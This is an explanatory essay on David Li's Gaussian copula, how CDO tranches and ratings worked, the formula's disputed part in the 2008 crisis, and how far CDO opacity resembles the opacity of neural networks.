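# The Gaussian copula and opaque CDOs as an analogy for black-box AI

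## How a CDO works and what Li's formula calculates

The Gaussian copula is a function that combines separate probabilities, such as the chance that each of a hundred companies will fail to repay its debts, into one probability distribution for the whole group. In the late 1990s and the 2000s, banks and credit rating agencies used models built on it to assess collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pool loans or bonds and sell claims on the pool in layers. David X. Li, then at the risk-measurement firm RiskMetrics, published the best-known statement of the method in 2000. Many CDOs built from American mortgages collapsed in 2007–08, and in 2009 the journalist Felix Salmon made Li's formula famous in a *Wired* article that blamed it for much of the damage.

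The episode has since often been compared to artificial intelligence. People who worry about neural networks, whose inner workings nobody fully understands, point out that finance once relied on a model that few of its users had examined. How good the comparison is depends partly on what the formula computes, which is hard to follow without knowing how a CDO divides losses.

### Pools, tranches and ratings

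To build a CDO, a bank sets up a separate legal entity, which buys a pool of loans or bonds and raises the money by selling securities to investors. The entity passes the borrowers' payments on to the investors in a fixed order. The securities are divided into layers called tranches. The lowest, the equity tranche, takes the first losses when borrowers default. The mezzanine tranche takes losses once the equity tranche is used up, and the senior tranche takes them last. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) gives typical proportions of about 80% of the pool's value in the senior tranche, 15% in the mezzanine and 5% in the equity. With these proportions, senior investors lose money only if losses exceed a fifth of the pool's value.

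Investors in the lower tranches take losses first, so they want a higher return. *Understanding the Risk of Synthetic CDOs* (Gibson, 2004), a Federal Reserve staff paper, prices a hypothetical $1 billion CDO on a hundred companies. The tranche that takes the first 3% of losses earns a premium of about 15 percentage points a year, the next 7% earns about 3 points, and the remaining 90% earns 0.07 points. The two lower tranches make up a tenth of the deal but carry between 70% and 90% of its risk, depending on the measure.

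Credit rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch grade debts by the chance of default or by the expected loss, from AAA downwards. Some investors are allowed to buy only debt above a certain grade, so a high rating widens the market for a security. The chance of default differs by only a few percentage points across the top grades. In Fitch's figures for corporate bonds, the chance of defaulting within ten years is 0.19% for an AAA bond and 3.74% for a BBB bond, which is near the bottom of investment grade.

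*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses two bonds to show how a pool of risky debts can yield a safe tranche. Each bond has a 10% chance of default and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and issues two $1 claims. The junior claim pays only if both bonds survive, while the senior claim pays unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the junior claim with probability 19%. With three bonds and three claims, the senior claim fails 0.1% of the time and the middle one 2.8%, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than any bond in the pool. A bank can also combine two of the 19% junior claims from separate pools and divide them again, creating a new senior claim that fails 3.6% of the time. A CDO made from the tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

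This arithmetic assumes that the bonds default independently. If the two bonds always default together, the pool behaves like a single bond, and the senior claim also fails 10% of the time. Real borrowers fall between these extremes, because a recession hurts most of them at once. An agency can grade one company's bonds without considering this, but anyone grading a senior tranche must estimate default correlation, the degree to which borrowers tend to default together.

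In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular premium to another, who promises to cover the loss if a named company defaults. It works much like insurance on the company's debt, except that the buyer need not own any of that debt. Banks also built "synthetic" CDOs from these swaps instead of actual loans. The premium was useful to Li because it puts a market price on the risk that a particular company will default.

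### From single borrowers to a joint probability

Li came to the problem from actuarial science. In *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, a history of these models based partly on interviews with people who built them, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) trace the idea to research on joint annuities, which pay out as long as either spouse is alive. Insurers had priced them as if the deaths of husband and wife were independent, despite the known "broken heart" syndrome, in which one death can hasten the other. Jed Frees, Jacques Carriere and Emiliano Valdez modelled the link with a copula and found that accounting for it lowered the value of a joint annuity by around 5%. Li, who had taught alongside Carriere, replaced the death of a spouse with the default of a company.

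*On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) begins by criticizing the existing practice of looking at whether two borrowers both default within a fixed period, usually a year. A correlation measured this way depends on the length of the period. For a couple aged 50, whether one dies within a year is barely correlated with whether the other does, while over a hundred years both are almost certain to die. A CDO also runs for many years, and a one-year figure does not determine what happens in the later years.

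Li treats the time until default, T, as a random variable. Its distribution function F(t) is the probability that the borrower has defaulted by time t. An equivalent description is the hazard rate h, the rate of default at a given moment among borrowers that have survived until then. If h is constant, F(t) = 1 − e^(−ht), so a hazard rate of 1% a year means a 4.9% chance of default within five years.

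Li recommends deriving this curve for each borrower from market prices, such as the extra yield that a company's bonds pay over government bonds, rather than from rating agencies' default histories or a theoretical model of the company's assets. Li argues that ratings group dissimilar companies together and that the agencies react more slowly than the market, as they did in the Asian crisis of the late 1990s. Converting prices into a curve requires an assumption about how much lenders recover after a default. The hazard rate is roughly the yearly premium divided by the share of the debt lost in a default. In Gibson's example, a premium of 0.6% and a recovery of 40% give 0.6%/0.6, or 1% a year. The resulting curve includes any errors in market prices, and it also reflects factors besides default risk that affect prices, such as how easily the bond trades.

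Suppose companies A and B each have a 5% chance of defaulting within a year. The two curves don't determine the chance that both default, which could be anywhere from zero, if B never defaults in a year when A does, to 5%, if they always default together. The problem, as Li writes, "has no unique solution", so somebody has to choose one.

A copula is a way of making that choice. Formally, it is a joint distribution for variables that are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Put in the individual default probabilities and it returns the joint one. Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution splits into the separate distributions of its variables and a copula that ties them together, so a modeller can settle each borrower's risk first and choose the pattern of dependence afterwards. With the Gaussian copula the result for two borrowers over one year is

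Pr[TA < 1, TB < 1] = Φ2(Φ⁻¹(FA(1)), Φ⁻¹(FB(1)), γ)

The left side is the probability that A and B both default within a year. TA and TB are their times until default, in years, and FA(1) and FB(1) are their separate one-year default probabilities, read off the two curves. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into the point on the bell curve with that much probability to its left. Φ2 is the two-variable version of Φ, which gives the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation γ (gamma) both fall below their respective points.

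For a 5% risk, the point is −1.645. If γ is 0, both variables fall below it 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%). This rises to about 0.71%, nearly three times as high, when γ is 0.3, and to 5% when γ is 1.

Using the bell curve was also a choice. Li's paper includes alternatives, such as a mixture copula in which the two borrowers share the same fate with some probability and are otherwise independent. Setting that probability to 0.3 gives almost the same rank correlation (a measure of how closely two variables rise and fall together) as the Gaussian copula at γ = 0.3. Yet the chance that both 5% borrowers default more than doubles, from 0.71% to about 1.7%, even though their individual risks are unchanged.

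Li chose the Gaussian copula largely because it was already in use. CreditMetrics, J.P. Morgan's 1997 system for measuring the risk of loan portfolios, treats a company's asset value as a normal variable and counts a default when that value falls below a threshold set by the company's default probability. Li showed that this gives the same one-year joint default probability as the formula above if γ equals the correlation between the two companies' asset values. CreditMetrics had been using a Gaussian copula without the name, and Li took γ from its asset correlations. Asset correlations can be much higher than the correlations between defaults. For two companies that each have a 5% default probability, γ = 0.3 implies a default correlation of only about 0.1.

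Li added the timing of defaults. For a portfolio of any size, a computer draws one normal variable per borrower, with the required correlations between them, and uses each borrower's curve to convert the variable into a default date. Repeating this many thousands of times gives a distribution of losses for any contract written on the portfolio.

### A worked example

The simulation is unnecessary for a large, uniform pool. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who had worked at Wells Fargo, found an exact solution for this case. His derivation circulated privately from 1987, and Li had seen a photocopy. *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002) gives the derivation.

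Every borrower has the same default probability p, and every pair has the same asset correlation ρ (rho), which plays the part of γ. Borrower i's asset value is

Xi = √ρ·Y + √(1−ρ)·Zi

where Y is a factor common to all, which one can think of as the state of the economy, and Zi is that borrower's own luck. Both are standard normal and independent of each other. The borrower defaults if Xi falls below Φ⁻¹(p). Once Y is known, only private luck remains, and in a very large pool private luck averages out, so the share of loans that default is fixed by Y alone. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, an average economy (Y = 0) brings defaults on 4.1% of the loans, and a downturn of two standard deviations brings defaults on 14%. With ρ = 0.3 the same downturn takes 26%.

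The probability that losses exceed a share x of the pool is then the probability that Y is bad enough:

P(loss > x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ)·Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

In this example, a senior tranche starts to lose money when losses pass 20%, and lenders recover nothing from a defaulted loan. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.842. The numerator is −1.645 + 0.949 × 0.842, or −0.846. Dividing by √0.1 gives −2.68, and about 0.37% of the bell curve's area lies below that point. Other inputs give the following results.

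| Default probability p | Correlation ρ | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.37%, or 1 in 270 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.3%, or 1 in 23 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 6.3%, or 1 in 16 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 14.6%, or 1 in 7 |

If the horizon is ten years, Fitch's default rates would put the tranche in the first row at AA+, one step below the top. Doubling the default probability or tripling the correlation would each lower it to BBB−, the last step of investment grade, and both together would lower it well into speculative grade. Doubling the default probability does more harm here than tripling the correlation, although it is easy to blame the correlation for the whole problem because it is the less familiar input.

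A tranche that loses money may lose only a little, though. Coval and colleagues simulated pools of a hundred bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years, and a senior tranche that absorbed losses beyond 12%. When they doubled the default probability to 10%, the tranche fell from AAA into the single-A range, but its expected payoff dropped by only 0.01%. They then pooled the mezzanine tranches of forty such CDOs and divided that pool into new tranches. The new mezzanine tranche also started at AAA, but the same doubling halved its expected payoff and dropped it below the lowest rating on the scale. A moderate error in the inputs therefore mostly affects the rating of an ordinary CDO, but it can destroy much of the value of a CDO-squared.

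Despite its name, the Gaussian copula model does not assume that portfolio losses follow a bell curve. In one of Vasicek's examples, with p = 1% and ρ = 0.4, a lender who wants no more than a 0.1% chance of running out of capital needs enough to cover 11 standard deviations of losses, compared with 3.1 under a bell curve. The model can therefore represent large losses, provided that p and ρ are right. Vasicek notes that calculating how likely a tranche is to suffer losses requires the actual probability of default, while pricing it requires a "risk-neutral" probability, which is adjusted for the reward that investors demand for bearing risk.

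### Who gains from correlation

Higher correlation hurts the senior tranche but benefits some other parties. Li gives the example of a contract that pays one dollar at the first default among five borrowers, if it comes within two years. Each borrower has a hazard rate of 10% a year, and the interest rate is also 10%. If the borrowers are independent, their hazard rates add up to 50% a year, and the contract is worth $0.5823. If they are perfectly correlated, they behave like a single borrower, and it is worth $0.1648. The holder is better off if the borrowers are independent, because that gives five separate chances of a payout, while the seller is better off if their defaults are correlated.

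Gibson finds the same pattern in the yearly premium for insuring against the first default among five real companies. At zero correlation the premium is 3.52%, the sum of the five separate premiums. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 1.68%, not far above the 1.46% for General Motors, the riskiest of the five. According to the lecture slides *Models for Default Correlation* (2007), any such contract must cost more than insuring the riskiest company alone and less than insuring all the companies separately.

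The holder of a CDO's equity tranche is in much the same position as the seller of that contract. High correlation makes it more likely that almost nobody defaults, which is very good for the equity tranche. It also makes it more likely that a great many default, but that costs the holder no more than the stake already at risk. The senior tranche has the opposite exposure, and the effect on the mezzanine tranche can go either way. Correlation doesn't change the expected loss on the whole pool, only how that loss is divided among the tranches. A bank therefore can't choose one correlation that is cautious for every tranche, because a figure set too low understates the senior tranche's risk and one set too high understates the equity tranche's.

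### What the model assumes

A pool of 100 loans contains 4,950 pairs of borrowers, and the version in the worked example gives all of them the same correlation. Li's general formula allows a different correlation for each pair, and the single number appears only in the numerical example. The single number caught on because it made the model fast and easy to fit. Vasicek offers some evidence that uniformity does little harm: the simple formula matched the tail of a much more detailed simulation of a real bank's 479 loans, which used fourteen common factors instead of one. But that test compared one model with another, not with recorded losses. Traders could also run the model backwards to find the correlation implied by a tranche's market price. Since correlation is a property of the pool, every tranche should have given the same answer, but Donnelly and Embrechts point out that the answers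 differed. MacKenzie and Spears add that for some tranches the calculation produced two correlations or none at all.

The model gives every borrower a default date, but it draws all the dates from curves fixed on the day of the valuation and doesn't describe how premiums or correlations might change as trouble develops. Donnelly and Embrechts call copulas "inherently static" for this reason. They also object that the model doesn't represent the causes of default. A user can label Y "the economy", but Y doesn't include house prices or interest rates. To estimate how a fall in house prices would affect a tranche, the user must first decide, outside the model, how that fall would change p and ρ.

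The last assumption is that joint extremes become nearly independent far enough out in the tail, which is true of a Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1. With γ = 0.3 again, the chance that B defaults given that A has is about 14% if each has a 5% risk, 5.6% if each has a 1% risk, and 1.5% if each has a 0.1% risk. It keeps shrinking towards zero as defaults become rarer, although at 1.5% B's risk is still fifteen times its usual level. Under the mixture copula described earlier, the chance never drops below 30%, however rare the defaults.

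Donnelly and Embrechts illustrate the difference with 5,000 random points from a Gaussian copula and 5,000 from another type, the Gumbel copula, both with a correlation of about 0.7. Both variables were more than two standard deviations above average in 43 of the Gaussian points and 70 of the Gumbel points. Beyond three standard deviations, the counts were 1 and 5. Those last counts are too small to prove anything by themselves, but a proof of the mathematical property behind them had been in print since 1960. Embrechts mentioned the property in a talk at Columbia University in March 1999. During the coffee break, Li told him that he wanted to apply copulas to new credit derivatives such as CDOs.

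## What part the formula played in the 2008 crisis

### Salmon's case against the formula

In February 2009 *Wired* ran Felix Salmon's *Recipe for Disaster*, subtitled "The Formula That Killed Wall Street". The article won the American Statistical Association's 2010 award for statistical reporting, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* praised it for making the Gaussian copula clear to people who know little mathematics.

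Salmon writes that investors in the 1990s avoided mortgage pools unless Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies, guaranteed them, because nobody could measure how likely homeowners were to default together. Li's formula seemed to solve this problem with a single correlation number. Salmon argues that once banks and rating agencies had that number, they stopped examining the securities inside a pool. They could turn almost any debts into AAA securities, and the CDO market grew from $275 billion in 2000 to $4.7 trillion in 2006.

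In Salmon's account, the correlation number came from the prices of credit default swaps. Those swaps had existed for less than a decade, a period when house prices soared, so correlations looked low. When house prices fell across the country, correlations rose sharply. Managers failed to see this coming partly because the results came from "black box" computer models, which were hard to check against common sense. The quants, who build finance's models, knew more about the weaknesses, but their managers decided where the money went. Managers who could not follow the mathematics could still understand a single number. Kai Gilkes, a credit analyst who had spent ten years at rating agencies, told Salmon that Li was not to blame. Salmon adds that the real danger arose because every trader adopted the model.

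Salmon also reports that experts had warned the banks. Paul Wilmott, a consultant in quantitative finance, wrote in 1998 that correlations between financial quantities are "notoriously unstable". Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, told banks that the copula was unsuitable for valuation or risk management whenever they asked him to explain it. Li's own warning that "very few people understand the essence of the model" comes from Whitehouse's *Slices of Risk*, a *Wall Street Journal* article of September 2005, in which Li added that nobody had a better model yet. Duffie said in the same article that the market had stretched the model beyond its appropriate use, but he also gave Li credit for helping the market grow. In an interview with Puccetti and Scherer (2018), *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome*, Li recalled that Duffie used to say he disliked copulas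 but hadn't found a better solution.

In *WARNING*, a paper on the limits of mathematical models in finance, Lo and Mueller (2010) observe that the warnings contradict Salmon's title. If banks knew about the flaws and kept using the formula because they were making money, the formula can't have caused the crisis by itself.

### Where the correlation came from

Salmon is wrong about the source of the correlation. Li's paper used market prices only for each borrower's own default risk, and asset correlations for the dependence between borrowers. Li told Puccetti and Scherer that most of the work took place at Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce, where the team estimated these correlations from a model of share prices. From 2003–04, banks also traded standardized tranches on fixed lists of companies, and traders could infer a correlation from the tranche prices. None of these methods measured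 how credit default swaps had moved together during the housing boom.

The complaint about using a single correlation is stronger. In *Credit Models and the Crisis*, Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti (2009) criticize the market for replacing the 7,750 correlations between pairs of companies in a standard list of 125 with one. But Li says his paper offered a general framework and did not specifically recommend the Gaussian copula, let alone the version with one correlation.

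Lo and Mueller also doubt that a longer price history would have helped. Robert Shiller's index of American house prices shows no significant national fall between 1933 and the crisis, so they think seven decades of data would have produced much the same estimates. Data from the early 1930s would have included a fall, but an analyst would have had to decide how relevant Depression-era mortgages were to subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit.

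### Why banks kept a model they disliked

MacKenzie and Spears tested the idea that the model fooled its users. Their second article, *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (2014), draws on 114 interviews with people in the market, 29 of them with quants. Eight of the interviews with quants took place before the summer of 2007, so hindsight can't have influenced them. Five of the eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth, a junior quant at a hedge fund, liked its speed and flexibility but conceded that it underestimated extreme events. Five people is a small sample, and the trouble of 2005, described below, may have influenced them. Still, MacKenzie and Spears found nobody who accepted the model's results uncritically.

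The most common complaint was about the "correlation skew", the traders' name for the mismatch between the correlations implied by different tranches of one pool. The most senior tranche always needed a higher correlation than the mezzanine ones. One interviewee's explanation was that the model might put a fair premium on the safest tranche at 0.03% a year, but investors held out for about 0.1% because the lower premium didn't justify reading the prospectus and hiring a lawyer. Quants made the model fit by giving each tranche its own correlation, which contradicted the model's assumptions. One quant called the result "an elaborate interpolation" rather than a model.

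The Gaussian copula stayed in use partly because it gave traders a common way to compare CDOs. CDOs differ so much that their prices are hard to compare, but traders who used the same model could compare the correlations that the prices implied. A hedge fund manager described agreeing on a correlation of 12% at the end of the day, so that both sides could adjust the price fairly if the market moved overnight.

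The model also affected pay. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year contract for 100 when it is worth 95. If the bank records the profit of 5 immediately, it counts towards that year's bonus. If the bank spreads the profit over ten years, the trader will probably have left before most of it is recorded. The energy company Enron had recorded such profits indiscriminately, and after it went bankrupt in 2001, auditors wanted evidence that a valuation rested on observable inputs and that the trader had hedged the risk. In practice they accepted a correlation as "observed" if a trader had inferred it from market prices with the standard Gaussian model. One quant told MacKenzie and Spears in January 2007 that a model's most important job in an investment bank was to be "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

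A trader with a better model would have gained little. The bank's risk controllers used the Gaussian copula, so they saw positions hedged with any other model as unsafe. Other banks set prices with it too, so the better hedge could lose money for years. A monthly service called Totem asked banks to price the same hypothetical CDOs and showed each bank how far its prices were from the average. Even J.P. Morgan, whose quants designed the version that became the standard, didn't adopt it for its own valuations until a year later, and did so because everyone else had.

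### The correlation crisis of May 2005

The model had a serious public failure two years before the mortgage losses began. Hedge funds had been selling insurance on the equity tranches of corporate CDOs and hedging by buying insurance on safer tranches. In a typical trade described by Whitehouse, a fund that agreed to cover the first $10 million of losses received $3.5 million at once and $500,000 a year. According to the model, the fund could offset the risk by buying insurance on $20 million of a safer tranche for $415,000 a year.

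The hedge worked if the risk of all the companies rose or fell together. On 5 May 2005 Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford below investment grade, while the outlook for most other companies hardly changed. Two weak companies threatened the equity tranche but not the safer one. Within two weeks the upfront price of insuring the equity tranche rose to about $6.5 million, which left the fund with a paper loss of nearly $3 million and almost no gain on its hedge. Funds that tried to get out of the trade pushed the price up further. The skew grew so steep that on some days no correlation value could make the standard model match market prices.

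Accounts of the cause differ. A banker told the *Financial Times* at the time that people had thought the models "almost infallible", but one of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees said no trader was stupid enough to think such a hedge would work whatever happened. Whitehouse notes that users could have changed the assumption that all the companies' prices would move together, but that some did not.

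From 2007 the model failed more often. Investors feared a general collapse, and insurance on the most senior tranches became so expensive that the model could not match the price at any correlation. Banks had usually assumed that lenders recover 40% of a defaulted debt, so even if every company in the pool defaulted, the model allowed for losses of only 60%. Quants fixed this by letting recoveries fall when the economy was bad, and most banks kept using the model.

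Banks lost money on corporate CDOs, in some cases a billion dollars or more. Losses large enough to bring down a global bank, which MacKenzie and Spears put at $20–50 billion, came from a different product.

### How the agencies rated mortgage CDOs

The product was the ABS CDO, whose pool consists mostly of tranches of earlier mortgage pools. As of October 2008, Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion on ABS CDOs, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion, according to Ichimura (2009), a summary of Benmelech and Dlugosz's *The Credit Rating Crisis*. MacKenzie and Spears add $22 billion for the Swiss bank UBS.

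ABS CDOs made up only 3% of the CDOs issued in 1997–99. When the business grew, from 2001 onwards, the rating agencies already had separate groups for mortgage-backed securities and CDOs. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), based on 87 interviews, shows how far the two groups' methods had diverged. The mortgage group first rated the tranches that went into an ABS CDO's pool. The CDO group then analysed those tranches almost as if they were corporate bonds.

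The rating agencies' CDO groups did use Gaussian models, but mostly one-period models like CreditMetrics, which did not model the timing of defaults as Li's did. Standard & Poor's introduced a one-period model, CDO Evaluator, in November 2001 and moved to a version like Li's only in December 2005. Fitch kept its one-period model, and Moody's seems to have done the same. Li remembers all three agencies adopting the Gaussian copula around 2004 or 2005, but the 2001 date for Standard & Poor's is more reliable because MacKenzie and Spears take it from the agency's own announcement.

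The most important inputs were default probabilities and correlations. The rating agencies estimated default probabilities from past defaults, but subprime mortgage securities dated only from the 1990s, and since then house prices had risen almost continuously and the United States had gone through one mild recession. The agencies had hardly any data on correlations and relied largely on judgment. Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two securities from the same sector, such as subprime mortgages, the same figure it used for two companies in the same industry.

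The comparison with companies was poor. A carmaker can fail for reasons of its own, such as bad management or an unpopular model. In a pool of several thousand mortgages, the borrowers' individual misfortunes mostly average out, leaving mainly the risk that all the borrowers share, such as a national fall in house prices. Tranches from two such pools are therefore likely to fail together.

Vasicek's formula gives a rough idea of how much these errors could matter. Suppose that a large pool consists of BBB tranches, each with the 3.74% ten-year default risk of a BBB corporate bond, and that a tranche pays nothing if it defaults. The table shows the chance that the top 60% of the pool loses money.

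| Default probability of each BBB tranche | Correlation | Chance that the top 60% loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 3.74% | 0.3 | 0.21% |
| 3.74% | 0.9 | 3.6% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 12.5% |
| 20% | 0.9 | 21% |

With the inputs in the first row, more than half of a pool of BBB securities is about as safe as an AAA bond, which defaults 0.19% of the time. If the true correlation is 0.9, the supposed AAA tranche is about as risky as the BBB tranches inside it. A default probability of 20% raises the risk even more. The 0.9 and 20% are only illustrations, but all four rows use the same Gaussian formula.

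CDO issuers knew how to exploit the rating agencies' models. Standard & Poor's let anyone download its model, CDO Evaluator, so an issuer could test a pool of assets before submitting it for a rating. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had run optimization programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still allow large AAA tranches, and a third worked for a firm that sold such software to investment banks. Securities usually offer a high yield because investors consider them risky, so the programs tended to select assets that were riskier than their ratings implied.

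Demand from CDOs then changed the mortgage market. CDO managers, who mainly needed securities with the right rating, displaced the traditional buyers of the lower mortgage tranches, who had examined the loans very carefully. With less scrutiny of the loans, the agencies' records of past defaults became less reliable for predicting new ones. MacKenzie and Spears conclude that using models with low default probabilities and modest correlations helped cause a huge wave of highly correlated defaults.

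### Formula, inputs, ignorance or incentives

The evidence that a false formula was the main cause of the crisis is weak. The rating agencies mostly did not use Li's version, and the bank departments that used the most advanced versions had survivable losses. The Gaussian copula does underestimate the probability of extreme joint defaults, but a different copula might not have changed much. Li told Puccetti and Scherer that quants at Lehman Brothers spent a couple of years promoting the Student's t copula, which allows for more joint extremes, and that users found it made little difference when they valued CDO tranches. This is only Li's recollection, and he has a reputation to defend.

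The Gaussian copula also remained in use after the crisis. Li said in 2018 that it was still the standard for credit portfolios. According to the blog post *The Formula That Killed Wall Street is Alive and Well*, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, found in 2011 that 83% of the banks using copulas for operational risk (losses from fraud, errors and the like) used a Gaussian one. Its continued use is poor evidence that the model is accurate, since banks had many other reasons to keep it.

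Bad inputs are a much better supported explanation. Li, who had moved to mortgages a few years before the crisis, recalls that his team soon found new subprime loans defaulting at three to five times the rate of earlier ones, and sometimes at six or seven times. The team estimated that if the trend continued, the bonds in a leading subprime index would be worth 30 or 40 cents on the dollar, yet they were trading at close to full price. Brigo and colleagues, who had published criticisms of the market's correlation methods in 2006, also blame the data more than the models for the trouble with mortgage CDOs. Some of the data reflected fraud, and in one large mortgage pool the issuer listed more than 2% of the properties as of unknown type. Salmon was therefore right that the boom years had distorted the models, but the distortion came mainly through the default probabilities. The correlations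 were wrong because the agencies had borrowed them from corporate bonds.

Some people in the CDO market were ignorant about the models, but the quants at investment banks were not. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed ABS CDOs which correlation model it had used, the person stared blankly, because the firm had never had one. Many investors likewise left the analysis to the rating agencies. Lo and Mueller accept Salmon's point that senior managers lacked the necessary skills, and argue that banks needed more people with quantitative training at the top. The blogger mathbabe disagrees in *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game* (2012), arguing that the people in charge usually understood a model well enough to see how to game it, while the quants who knew its flaws had little power and were well paid. Her post is an opinion piece and offers no systematic evidence about managers.

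Bad incentives explain much of what ignorance doesn't. Traders wanted their bonuses, and issuers wanted large AAA tranches. The agencies had a commercial reason not to look too closely. Gilkes told Salmon that if the agencies had allowed for falling house prices, they "would have never rated a single mortgage-backed CDO". Ichimura reports that tranches rated by only one agency, particularly Standard & Poor's, were more likely to be downgraded, which may mean that some issuers shopped around for the most generous rating. These incentives would also explain why the bad inputs stayed in use for so long.

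They don't fully explain why the banks themselves lost so much. A bank that knew its AAA tranches were unsafe would have sold them all. More likely, some people inside the banks knew, but those who set the bank's overall position either didn't hear of it or weren't persuaded. Li says that having the best modellers did not mean a firm could "get the message to the top", and gives the example of UBS, which employed the highly ranked mortgage analyst Laurie Goodman and still had one of the largest losses on Wall Street.

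Goldman Sachs may be an exception. It estimated the default risk of ABS CDOs from current market prices instead of past defaults, and in late 2006 it began to leave the subprime market and bet against it. MacKenzie and Spears suspect that the method partly explains the decision, but lawsuits against Goldman prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

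## What was hidden in a CDO and what is hidden in a neural network

The comparison between CDOs and AI has no standard statement. Most people who draw it mention 2008 as a warning and leave the reasoning to the reader. Reconstructed from several versions, the argument has four premises:

1. Banks, rating agencies and investors relied on products and models that they did not understand.
2. Their lack of understanding was a main cause of the disaster.
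3. Organisations now use neural networks that they do not understand.
4. The danger arises in the same way.

The argument from opaque CDOs is that high-stakes uses of neural networks should wait until people understand them better. The claim that AI companies' borrowing resembles the mortgage boom is separate. It is about how firms pay for AI, and it could be true even if everyone understood the networks perfectly.

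### Who has made the comparison

An early version of the analogy comes from Cathy O'Neil, who writes the mathbabe blog and was a quant at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw during the crisis. Her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) uses the title phrase for opaque models that do harm on a large scale. Its examples include the risk model for mortgage securities and the scoring system that led Washington, D.C., to dismiss 206 teachers in 2011. One of them, Sarah Wysocki, had excellent reviews from her principal and from parents, but a consultancy's formula made up half of her evaluation, and she could find nobody to explain her score. O'Neil also sees parallels between the finance and data industries, which recruit the same graduates and treat income as proof that the work is worthwhile. Her main examples, though, are systems for scoring people rather than neural networks.

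O'Neil's account of the mortgage models also fits the first premise badly. She writes that the ratings "were designed to be opaque and mathematically intimidating", partly so that buyers would not see the risk. The mathematician Peter Woit goes further in a blog post on her book, calling the models "a straightforward accessory to fraud" whose main purpose was to keep outsiders from understanding what was happening. If that is right, the sellers understood their products well enough and profited from the buyers' ignorance.

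According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), the notes for a course at the University of Cambridge, the mathematicians who built and priced CDOs understood neither the assets nor the model well enough to use them safely. Chiodo draws a rule from the formula that traders used to price options before the 1987 stock market crash: "If we don't understand the derivation, then we can't know the limitations." Chiodo adds that when everyone uses the same wrong model, the error may not show until the whole system fails. A later lecture tells developers to ask whether they can explain their systems' outputs and whether outsiders can audit them.

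Some company blogs make the comparison more explicitly. Plisio's *What Is Black Box AI?*, an undated post, describes a network that identifies pandas with 99% accuracy but is really detecting the bamboo in the background, so it fails on a panda without bamboo. The post likens this to the Value-at-Risk models of 2008, which estimate how much a portfolio might lose over a short period and worked well until markets became extreme. CDOs were rated with different models. A newsletter from FinBox, a financial technology company, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, admitting that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and says anyone who relies on AI for critical financial decisions should be alarmed. These posts show that people are making the comparison, but they do little to test it.

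### What exactly was opaque

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity. A company may keep a system secret, or the people affected may lack the technical skill to follow it. The third kind remains even for a skilled person with full access, because a machine-learning system works at a scale and in a way that do not match human reasoning.

Li's formula was opaque only to people who didn't know the mathematics. Li published it, it fits on one line, and anyone trained in probability can change an input and see how the result changes. The rating agencies' models were hardly secret either, since Standard & Poor's let people download its model.

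The contents of a CDO were harder to see. Part of the difficulty was secrecy, but much of it was the work of examining them, which Burrell's scheme doesn't treat as a separate category. A CDO-squared might hold 100 CDOs, each holding 100 mortgage tranches, each drawn from a pool of 3,000 loans. Its value would then depend on up to 30 million mortgages, although some would appear more than once. An investor with unlimited time could look up the borrower, house and paperwork for every one. According to O'Neil, people eventually had to do this sort of work after the crash, because the algorithms were useless for valuing the securities. Staff had to sift slowly through the mortgages while the debts kept losing value.

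A person can have complete access to a neural network and still not understand how it works. Some companies publish their networks' weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output. Anyone with the right hardware can read every weight and repeat every step of the calculation, but nobody wrote down the procedure that the network follows. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors. No engineer chooses any particular weight, whereas Li chose the bell curve and could give a reason for it. The resulting procedure need not divide the task into steps that a person would recognise. Burrell's example is a small network that reads handwritten digits without first looking for the loops and strokes a person might look for.

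*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) makes the same point with an analogy from physics. Newton's equations describe exactly how three bodies attract one another, but they give no general formula for where the bodies will be later. Knowing all the parts of a system does not guarantee the ability to predict or explain what it does.

The closest match to a CDO's contents is a network's training data. As with the mortgages, anyone willing to pay for the labour of reading the data could have found out what was in it. Sarkar estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from roughly 245 billion words. A thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read them. ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million labelled pictures, contained hundreds of photographs of real people with insulting labels, and thousands of researchers built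 models on it before anyone set out to check.

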